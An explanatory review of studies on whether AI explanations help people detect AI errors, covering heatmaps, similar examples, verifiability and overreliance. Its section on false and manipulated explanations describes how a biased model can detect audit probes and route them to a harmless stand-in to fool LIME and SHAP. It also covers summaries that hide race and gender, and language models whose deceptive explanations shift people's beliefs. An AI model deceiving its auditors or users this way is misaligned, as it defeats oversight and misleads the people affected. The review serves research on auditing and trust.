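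Overload is a less plausible cause when the explanation is just a few highlighted words. Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that highlights affect which parts of the text people read. If a review opens with praise and ends with complaints, people who see the opening highlighted may stop before the complaints. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations on reviews, about three in ten said they used them to read faster. Highlighting evidence for both answers made people less inclined to accept the AI's choice, which fits this account. But a second set of highlights also shows people that the AI's answer is open to doubt, and that alone could make them more careful.

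Many people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To screen out careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. About 87 percent missed it, although participants did roughly as well overall as people in an earlier laboratory study.

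Everyone who missed the instruction had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. In general, people spent about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their own answer. This saves time, but it means that people scrutinize an AI error least when they have made the same mistake.

People may accept wrong answers because they take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Shallow reading doesn't explain the acceptance, since someone who skips the explanation could just as easily ignore the answer. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, experimenters asked people at a photocopier if they could go first. When the favor was small, people agreed more often if they heard a reason, even an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason made no difference when the favor was larger. Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a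 similar test in 2019 with a program that recommended meals. Among their 30 participants, explanations without content produced about as much trust as real ones.

Spillner and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They presented the same kind of information as highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. Among people with no experience of AI, the paragraph multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, while highlights had no significant effect. When the AI disagreed with these people, they switched in 77 percent of cases if it was right and 73 percent if it was wrong. That is a d' of about 0.1, which means the paragraph persuaded them but gave them almost no ability to tell good advice from bad.

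The estimate of 6.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 22. The researchers also tested the paragraph and the bar chart in a later round than the highlights and with a different model, so the format may not be the only cause.

### Why people feel helped

Explanations can also give people a false sense that they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand things like zippers and flush toilets, and lower their ratings after trying to explain step by step how they work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People who read an AI's explanation are rarely asked for the kind of step-by-step account that would dispel the illusion. Spillner and colleagues cite psychologist Ruth Byrne's warning that, because of this illusion, researchers should be careful about judging explanations by people's reports of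 trust and satisfaction. Experience may reinforce the false sense of understanding, because if the AI is usually right, people who find an explanation reassuring will usually be right to accept the answer.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared how much people liked an AI's explanations with how well they made decisions using them. The question was whether the meal in a photograph had more than a certain share of fat, and a simulated AI answered correctly 75 percent of the time. The AI explained its answers with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

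In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an exercise that researchers use in place of the real decision. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people doing the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
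| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer (proxy task) | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task showed no difference in usefulness between the two explanations, and it predicted the opposite of users' actual preference. The people making decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient list, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Their discrimination (d'), calculated from their accuracy, was about 1.1 with similar plates and 0.8 with ingredients. Both figures are too high because the calculation treats every match with the AI as an acceptance, but both come from the same people.

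Explanations raised overall accuracy in this experiment from 68 to 74 percent, though the group that saw the AI's answers without explanations had only 19 people. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and feeling that they understood it better. These reports were somewhat informative, since they rose along with accuracy, but they were higher for the display that was worse at exposing errors.

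Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient list took more effort to evaluate, so people accepted the AI's answer without checking it. People may also have thought that an AI with a more demanding explanation was more competent. The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the task. One said that if the AI could recognize a steak, "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do". But eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, as people doing the proxy task had. Talking through each decision probably made them think harder about the explanations, so a designer who relied on such interviews could also misjudge what ordinary users would do.

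Better-written explanations can seem more useful without measurably improving people's accuracy. For some participants, Bansal and colleagues had a team member choose the highlighted phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 53 percent of people found these explanations useful, compared with 38 percent for the software's highlights, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### False and manipulated explanations

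An explanation can persuade people even when it misdescribes the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model to predict whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. It used race and gender, the two features that law students had most wanted such a model to leave out. They then summarized the model in several sets of if-then rules. One set left out race and gender and used previous time in jail and missed court dates instead, which the students considered relevant. Its predictions still matched the model's in 98 percent of cases, because other facts about a defendant that correlate with race and gender can stand in for them.

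Of the students who saw the actual model, 9 percent said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88 percent of those who saw the misleading summary. Each group had only about ten people, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Among students whose summary listed race and gender along with the relevant features, just 10 percent trusted the model enough to deploy it, so the students clearly read what they were shown. Careful reading didn't protect those who saw the misleading summary, because it left out the race and gender features they were looking for.

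In that study the researchers designed the summary to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how the owner of a biased model could make standard explanation software produce a false account. LIME and SHAP, another widely used feature-attribution method, both change parts of an input, run the altered versions through the model and measure how the output changes. Many of these altered versions look nothing like real cases, and a simple classifier can learn to recognize them. The owner can therefore deploy a combined model:

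e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real defendants or loan applicants get decisions from f, but the explanation software mostly tests altered cases, which go to ψ, so its explanations describe ψ.

Slack and colleagues tried this with a model that classified Florida defendants by race alone. Race dropped from first place in LIME's ranking of features for every defendant they tested, and in SHAP's for 84 percent of them. Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed some decisions, so the combined model agreed with the biased one for only 91 percent of defendants. Researchers were still working on defenses in 2025, when *SHLIME* proposed one.

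An incorrect explanation can also accompany a correct answer. In a 2024 study of 160 people, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues found that such explanations lowered performance. People also did worse at the task once they no longer had the AI, because they had learned the faulty reasoning. Measuring only whether people accept good advice would not detect this harm.

Language models can produce plausible false explanations in any quantity, and they can give unfaithful reasons without anyone intending it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 589 people who rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their rating. The researchers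 had deliberately made about half the verdicts wrong.

Danry and colleagues found that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. They also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is less convincing because an honest verdict often confirms what the person already believes, which leaves less room for their rating to change.

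People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. But participants did respond to the quality of the argument, not only to the presence of an explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. The effect on true headlines was similar in size but not statistically significant.

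The earlier version also used trivia, and at least one item appears to be mislabeled. It labels an explanation that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange as deceptive, though the explanation is true. The main results don't depend on this item.

### Could people have checked?

One objection to these experiments is that they gave people no way to check the explanations, and this is a fair criticism of the headline study. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign, and nothing on the screen showed whether the tour existed.

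The bail study also supports the objection. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is far closer to the 9 percent who trusted the model when they saw it directly than to the 88 percent who trusted it after reading the misleading summary.

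The objection is weaker for the other experiments. Bansal and colleagues left the whole review or question on the screen, and most people could judge the reviews correctly without help. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. People had the information they needed to reject the wrong answers, but the explanations did not lead them to use it.

Those explanations also did little to make answers quicker or easier to check. A highlighted phrase shows that a review contains praise, but a person still has to read the rest to know whether the review is positive overall. A justification for a law school answer adds more text to read on top of the question.

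The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues comes closest to testing whether easier checking helps. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, anyone who compared the photograph with the four similar plates could see the mismatch. The ingredient lists could also reveal errors, such as a list that included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. But people had to read the list and compare it with the photograph, and they caught fewer errors with the lists than with the similar plates.

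## When do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations seem to help people catch an AI system's errors when the explanations make its answers much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people who accept wrong answers are often making a sensible choice about effort. Checking an answer takes time and concentration, while accepting it takes almost none, so people check only when they expect to gain enough to justify the effort.

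Vasconcelos and colleagues took this idea from behavioral economics and described it in words, but it amounts to a simple inequality. A person checks an answer when

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is what the person gains by catching an error, and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each maze they solve, values their time at 20 cents a minute and knows that the AI picks the wrong exit one time in five. Checking the AI's answer is worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds of their time. If the only way to check is to solve the maze themselves, which takes a minute, they will accept the answer. If the AI draws its route on the maze and tracing it takes ten seconds, they will check. If the AI instead gives written directions that take 45 seconds to follow, they will still accept the answer without checking. Someone who catches an error also has to find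 the right exit. If that takes a minute, catching the error is worth only 30 cents and checking is worth 18 seconds, which is still enough time to trace the route.

On this account, an explanation matters only if it reduces the effort of checking from above p × B to below it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, found no benefit because their explanations didn't do this.

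The inequality also implies that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI in the example were wrong in only 1 of 100 mazes, checking would be worth half a cent, or a second and a half of the person's time. Nearly every remaining error would get through, even though nobody had misjudged the AI. B includes only what the decision-maker stands to gain, so an error that harms a patient or an employer counts only as far as the decision-maker cares about it.

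### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the AI's chosen exit. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully would find the mistake.

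The table shows how much higher the odds of accepting a wrong answer were in one condition than in another. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not label the scale of their estimates, so these figures are correct only if it is log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone vs. highlighted route | Easy | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
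| Answer alone vs. highlighted route | Medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Answer alone vs. highlighted route | Hard | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Written route vs. highlighted route | Medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
| Written route vs. highlighted route | Hard | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs. 50 cents per maze | Hard | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

Highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes. They also made people more accurate there, which suggests that people got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, so people who had only become more suspicious of it would probably have scored lower. In the easy and medium mazes, the highlights had no clear effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the easy mazes as confirming their prediction of no difference, but the interval for that comparison is far too wide to show that the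 two conditions are the same. They also didn't test whether the benefit was larger in hard mazes than in medium ones.

Written routes did no better than the answer alone at any level of difficulty. They did no measurable harm either, so people in this task don't seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

In a small exploratory experiment with hard mazes, the researchers made the errors more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted route stopped at the wall it should not have crossed, and for 15 others, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, but they saw only about 45 between them, so the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 6 percent. A more serious problem is that software able to mark the illegal step would already have detected that the answer was unsupported and could withhold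 it.

Higher pay also reduced overreliance, but raising the bonus fiftyfold had a smaller effect than adding highlights did in the same experiment. Highlights had also worked in the earlier experiments, where people received a flat $4 and so had no financial reason to check anything. B must therefore include things like pride or enjoyment, and some participants did say the mazes were fun. This makes the account harder to refute, because a researcher who can't measure B can explain almost any result by assuming a different value for it.

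The last of the five experiments came closest to measuring how much people value explanations that save them effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the offer until participants had no clear preference. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written routes. They were willing to pay more for explanations that saved them more effort, although the sums were only a cent or two.

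The evidence for this account was weaker on a more realistic task. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the text supporting the AI's answer highlighted. They saw no sign of a large effect, stopped both studies early and did not report the results. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming it. That explanation may be right, but they proposed it only after seeing the results.

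### Hard to solve, easy to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* makes the stronger claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. One such problem is to determine whether three colors are enough to color every point in a network so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to settle this quickly for large networks, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a route through a maze can take much longer to find than to trace.

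Whether an explanation allows verification depends on the question as well as the format. If the AI claims that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, a person can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Highlighted praise in a review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive overall, because the rest of it may be critical. Similarly, to verify which of three maze exits is nearest, a person would need to see the routes to all three.

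Most feature attributions don't help people check an AI's answer because they describe how the AI reached it, which usually doesn't establish whether the answer is right. An AI can rely on sensible features and still be wrong. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices that reason may reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld allow for exceptions, such as a lung cancer classifier whose heatmap highlights something outside the lung, but they think errors this blatant are rare.

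They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the AI guessed the exit and drew the route afterwards, the route would misrepresent how the AI found the answer but would still prove that the exit was correct.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A fairer test would measure how long people take to check each answer with and without the explanation, then use the difference to predict where explanations help.

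In a 1986 study of groups working without AI, psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group could solve a mathematical problem if just one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. The others had to know enough to recognize a correct solution. The same explanation may therefore let an expert check an answer quickly without helping a beginner check it.

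### Saving time without checking

An explanation can speed up decisions without making the answers easier to verify. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 162 people judged answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs a search method ranked most relevant, and a third had only an explanation written by a language model.

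Irons and colleagues report each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers. Those averages imply roughly the following rates:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d') | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

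The three paragraphs cut the time people took by more than a quarter, with little loss in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The written explanations saved even more time, but mainly by making people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. People who read them accepted about three in five wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because most of the answers were right.

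The comparison puts written explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. These participants also had no source text to check the explanation against, unlike users of products that attach clickable sources to an answer.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

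*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kinds of help on two very different tasks. People chose the shape that completes a visual pattern in one, and answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) in the other.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 49.8 percent with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, with the explanation. Their confidence, however, barely changed when they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

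A second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20, and the AI was right on six of every ten puzzles. People working alone got 24.6 percent right, while the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent and did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, people shown written explanations found the right answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for people shown the AI's probability for each option. Differences in this rate across the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy equal, so some groups may have had harder puzzles.

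Written explanations worked much better on the LSAT questions. As before, the AI was right 60 percent of the time and each group had 20 people.

| Help with LSAT questions | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
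| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People with the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so following the AI more often can't explain this result. The gain in accuracy is large and statistically secure, but the evidence on catching errors is weaker. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for error recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake. Each group made only 80 decisions on wrong answers, and a simple test that treats those decisions as independent gives p of about 0.07 for the differences across the four groups.

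The explanations were also unusual because the researchers had asked the model to comment on every answer option, so participants probably read something closer to a comparison of the options than a defense of one answer. The study had no group that answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it can't show whether people with explanations did better than they would have alone.

These results fit the cost-benefit account fairly well. Readers have to match a written explanation of a visual puzzle to the shapes piece by piece, as with written directions through a maze, whereas an explanation of a verbal argument is in the same form as the argument. The results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's view that short justifications of LSAT answers don't allow verification. Perhaps comments on all the options do allow it, but nobody measured how long people took to check them.

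Cohen and colleagues made stronger claims in an earlier version of the paper. They described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate, and wrote that people did worse on the puzzles with written explanations than with probabilities. In the current version, they drop the phrase and state that the puzzle groups did not differ significantly. The LSAT figures are the same in both versions.

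### Questions with no cheap check

Many of the questions people bring to AI have answers that can't be checked the way a route through a maze can. Nobody can verify in advance whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. An explanation might still reveal that the AI used the wrong date of birth, but finding no such mistake doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

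Some checks also work in only one direction. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid route doesn't prove that there is none. The maze experiments avoided this problem by pairing every right answer with a valid route and every wrong answer with a visibly invalid one. Real explanations match the correctness of answers much less consistently.

Checking also gets harder when an answer draws on a lot of material. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy on short factual answers, but people with the full article were more accurate on lists and summaries than people with the written explanations. A reader can use three paragraphs to confirm where a study took place, but not to check that a summary left nothing important out. Checking is harder still for people who supervise AI on work they couldn't do themselves.

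In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Helena Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

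## Do heatmaps, similar examples and counterfactuals show people where a model fails?

An AI system makes errors on cases that fall between the boundary where the model changes its answer and the boundary where the right answer changes. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, take this distinction from earlier theoretical work. A heatmap describes only the model's boundary, so people need to know roughly where the right answer changes before they can use it to catch an error. Similar cases with known outcomes can give them some information about both boundaries.

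### What a feature attribution measures

Suppose a model estimates an 80 percent chance that a mole is malignant if it has both an irregular border and a dark patch, 30 percent if it has only the border, 20 percent if it has only the patch, and 10 percent if it has neither. The estimate for a mole with both features is 70 points higher than for a mole with neither, and a feature attribution divides those 70 points between the border and the patch.

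SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If the border comes first, it adds 20 points and the patch then adds 50. If the patch comes first, it adds 10 and the border then adds 60. The averages are 40 for the border and 30 for the patch. A real case has too many features for the software to try every order, so it estimates these averages.

LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered copies of the case, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If all four versions of the mole get equal weight, LIME also produces scores of 40 and 30. If the version with neither feature gets almost no weight, the scores are close to 60 and 50. A reader can't tell from either set of scores that the two features matter mostly in combination, or whether the mole is malignant.

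Gradient methods measure how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Integrated gradients refines this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM, another common method, uses the network's last layer of image features instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

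### Heatmaps and the errors people miss

Some heatmaps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. Plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network they randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

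With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores almost immediately became unrelated to the original ones, but the shape of the bird in the photograph remained visible. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the network had recognized the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with specially designed tasks, including some that used images with several objects, and guided backpropagation passed. The paper agrees that an explanation should depend on the model, but concludes that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a neural network looks like, so the maps can't be checked against it.

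People don't seem to treat a bad heatmap as a warning. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. People working alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and people who saw the model's guess were off by 8.4. Others saw the model's guess with a heatmap, which came from the model itself, from a second model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or from a random process that ignored the face. Their errors averaged 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years, respectively, and none of the differences between the heatmaps was significant.

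Participants rated the genuine heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 for how reasonable they seemed, and the random ones 4.7. One person noticed that the model recognized faces poorly, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Relying on the guesses was sensible in this experiment, because they came from the same fairly good model in every group. The study therefore suggests that faulty heatmaps don't stop people from relying on a model, but it doesn't show that ignoring the faults led to worse decisions. It also doesn't rule out a moderate loss of trust, since random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

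In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether people can use visual explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 small studies with 950 people, mostly on photographs of birds. Participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the name of the species, so they had to judge the prediction by its explanation. With GradCAM heatmaps, they believed 72 percent of the right predictions and 67 percent of the wrong ones (a d' of about 0.15). Across the four methods tested on birds, people believed between 54 and 67 percent of the wrong predictions.

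Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without explanations, so they can't rule out that people lean toward "correct" whatever they see. A second task avoided this problem by showing four possible species, each with its own explanation, and asking which was right. When the model's prediction was right, people using GradCAM heatmaps picked the right species 71 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 26 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The heatmaps were informative only when people could have safely accepted the model's answer without them.

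### Prototypes and similar examples

An explanation can also compare the input with examples from the model's training data. ProtoPNet, one of the models in the HIVE studies, learns prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs typical of each species. It compares them with parts of a new photograph and predicts the species with the highest weighted total of similarity scores. People believed 73 percent of its right predictions and 54 percent of its wrong ones, a d' of about 0.5.

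One difficulty is that people and models don't agree about what looks similar. In the HIVE study, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with those of ProtoTree, a model that arranges prototypes in a series of yes-or-no decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the model's similarity scores and asked for finely graded ratings, which are unreliable because people interpret vague scales differently.

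A simpler method shows the nearest neighbors, the training examples that the model represents most similarly to the new case. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with sets of three neighbors from the predicted category. In the study, 320 people judged whether a classifier's labels were right, and everyone also saw the classifier's confidence score.

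| Display | Accuracy, everyday images | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The third display marked whatever object stood out in the picture, without using the classifier, yet it helped people about as much as GradCAM did. On everyday images, neighbors helped significantly more than either heatmap. For example, when the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbors had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

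In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, showing people similar examples (nearest neighbors) made them do worse on dog breeds. Two-thirds of the classifier's labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the images to fool it. For altered dog photographs, the similar examples often came from a breed that an ordinary person could not tell from the real one. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match the full dataset, people who saw similar examples did better on dogs than any other group, at 82.9 percent. Similar examples can therefore expose an error only if the person can see the difference between the two categories.

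### Which examples to show

Two later studies tried to make such differences easier to see, using photographs of similar-looking birds. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) drew boxes around the parts of each neighbor that matched parts of the new photograph. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed one neighbor from each of the five likeliest species instead of five from the predicted species. The classifiers correctly identified 83 to 89 percent of ordinary test photographs, but the experimenters chose images so that about half the answers were wrong. The last two columns of the table apply each group's acceptance rates to both levels of accuracy.

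| Study and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Correct judgments, AI right 50% | Correct judgments, AI right 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: confidence score only | 90% | 59% | 1.05 | 66% | 83% |
| 2022: nearest neighbors | 96% | 67% | 1.35 | 65% | 87% |
| 2022: neighbors with matched parts | 86% | 47% | 1.17 | 70% | 81% |
| 2023: neighbors from predicted species | 91% | 78% | 0.58 | 57% | 81% |
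| 2023: neighbors from five species | 80% | 51% | 0.82 | 65% | 75% |

Most of the difference between plain neighbors and matched parts in the 2022 study is in people's threshold for accepting an answer. Matched parts made people stricter, which helps when half the answers are wrong. The 2022 paper recommends matched parts and describes plain neighbors as fooling people into trusting wrong answers, but if people kept the same habits with a classifier that was right 85 percent of the time, plain neighbors would do best, and no other display in the table would beat accepting everything. People might not keep the same habits, though. Each group in the study also judged a different classifier's answers, so small differences in d' mean little.

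In the 2023 study, showing several species raised d' and also made people stricter. People who see a neighbor from a rival species learn that a close alternative exists, which non-birdwatchers may not know. In the 2022 study's other task, on everyday objects, people already knew the alternatives, and the boxes made no significant difference. In that task, people who saw only a confidence score did better than any group with examples.

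Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, found a way of choosing examples that helped people reject a model's errors without making them more suspicious of its correct answers. The model classified handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian script that the 98 participants were unlikely to know. When a model misreads a numeral, the numeral's nearest neighbors in the predicted class tend to be badly written ones that look like it, which makes the error seem plausible. Their method instead uses LIME and a related technique to find the image regions that matter for each class, then picks the examples that are closest, in those regions, to the median of the class's images.

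People rated how correct the model seemed on a five-point scale. They rated its errors 2.49 when shown typical examples and 2.83 when shown nearest neighbors, but their ratings of its right answers were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. This pattern fits with typical examples helping people tell errors from right answers better than nearest neighbors do, and it suggests that the examples most similar by the model's measure are often the wrong ones to show.

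### Examples that include the model's mistakes

The studies of birds and numerals used examples to show what a category looks like. Chen and colleagues also showed the AI's prediction and the true answer for each example. They asked 26 people, mostly with experience of machine learning, to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession an online biography described. Participants first judged 16 cases alone. Later they saw the same cases with the AI's prediction, half with LIME scores and half with two nearest neighbors, and thought aloud as they decided.

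Participants got 88 percent of the cases right when the AI was right, whether they saw LIME scores or neighbors. When the AI was wrong, they got 21 percent right with LIME scores and 44 percent with neighbors. Overall accuracy with neighbors was about 71 percent on both tasks, compared with 60 to 61 percent for people alone and 62.5 percent for the AI. The sample is small and nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether neighbors helped more than the prediction alone would have.

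In the recorded comments, people gave three kinds of reason for overruling the AI. Sometimes they had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Sometimes they disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature, or noticed an important difference between the case and an example. And sometimes the explanation suggested that this particular prediction was unreliable. Highlighted words made it harder for people to form their own view, because people scanned the colors instead of reading. They could more easily ignore the similar examples until they had read the case.

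The counts published by Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI's record on the neighbors was much of what helped people spot its errors. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong on both neighbors. People answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong on both neighbors in the 130 decisions where its prediction was right. Mistakes on both neighbors were therefore a reliable warning sign, but they appeared for fewer than a third of the errors.

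Explanations can improve decisions without showing people where a model fails. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews and found that examples and LIME highlights improved decisions. Highlights on randomly chosen words also improved them, although people can't have learned anything about the model from those.

### Counterfactuals and contrasts

The mole with an 80 percent chance of malignancy would have been labeled benign if its border had been regular or if it had lacked the dark patch. Either change could serve as the counterfactual, so the software has to select which one to report. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests explanations on AI models instead of human participants, uses a typical procedure. It reverses yes-or-no features and searches numerical features in steps of 0.01 for the nearest value that changes the label.

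Like a heatmap, a counterfactual can expose an error if it points to something irrelevant, such as a ruler in the photograph, but it usually points to a sensible feature whether the answer is right or wrong. In a 2022 experiment with 127 people, Greta Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals helped people predict a simple AI system's decisions better than descriptions with no explanation, but no better than causal explanations. People still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more.

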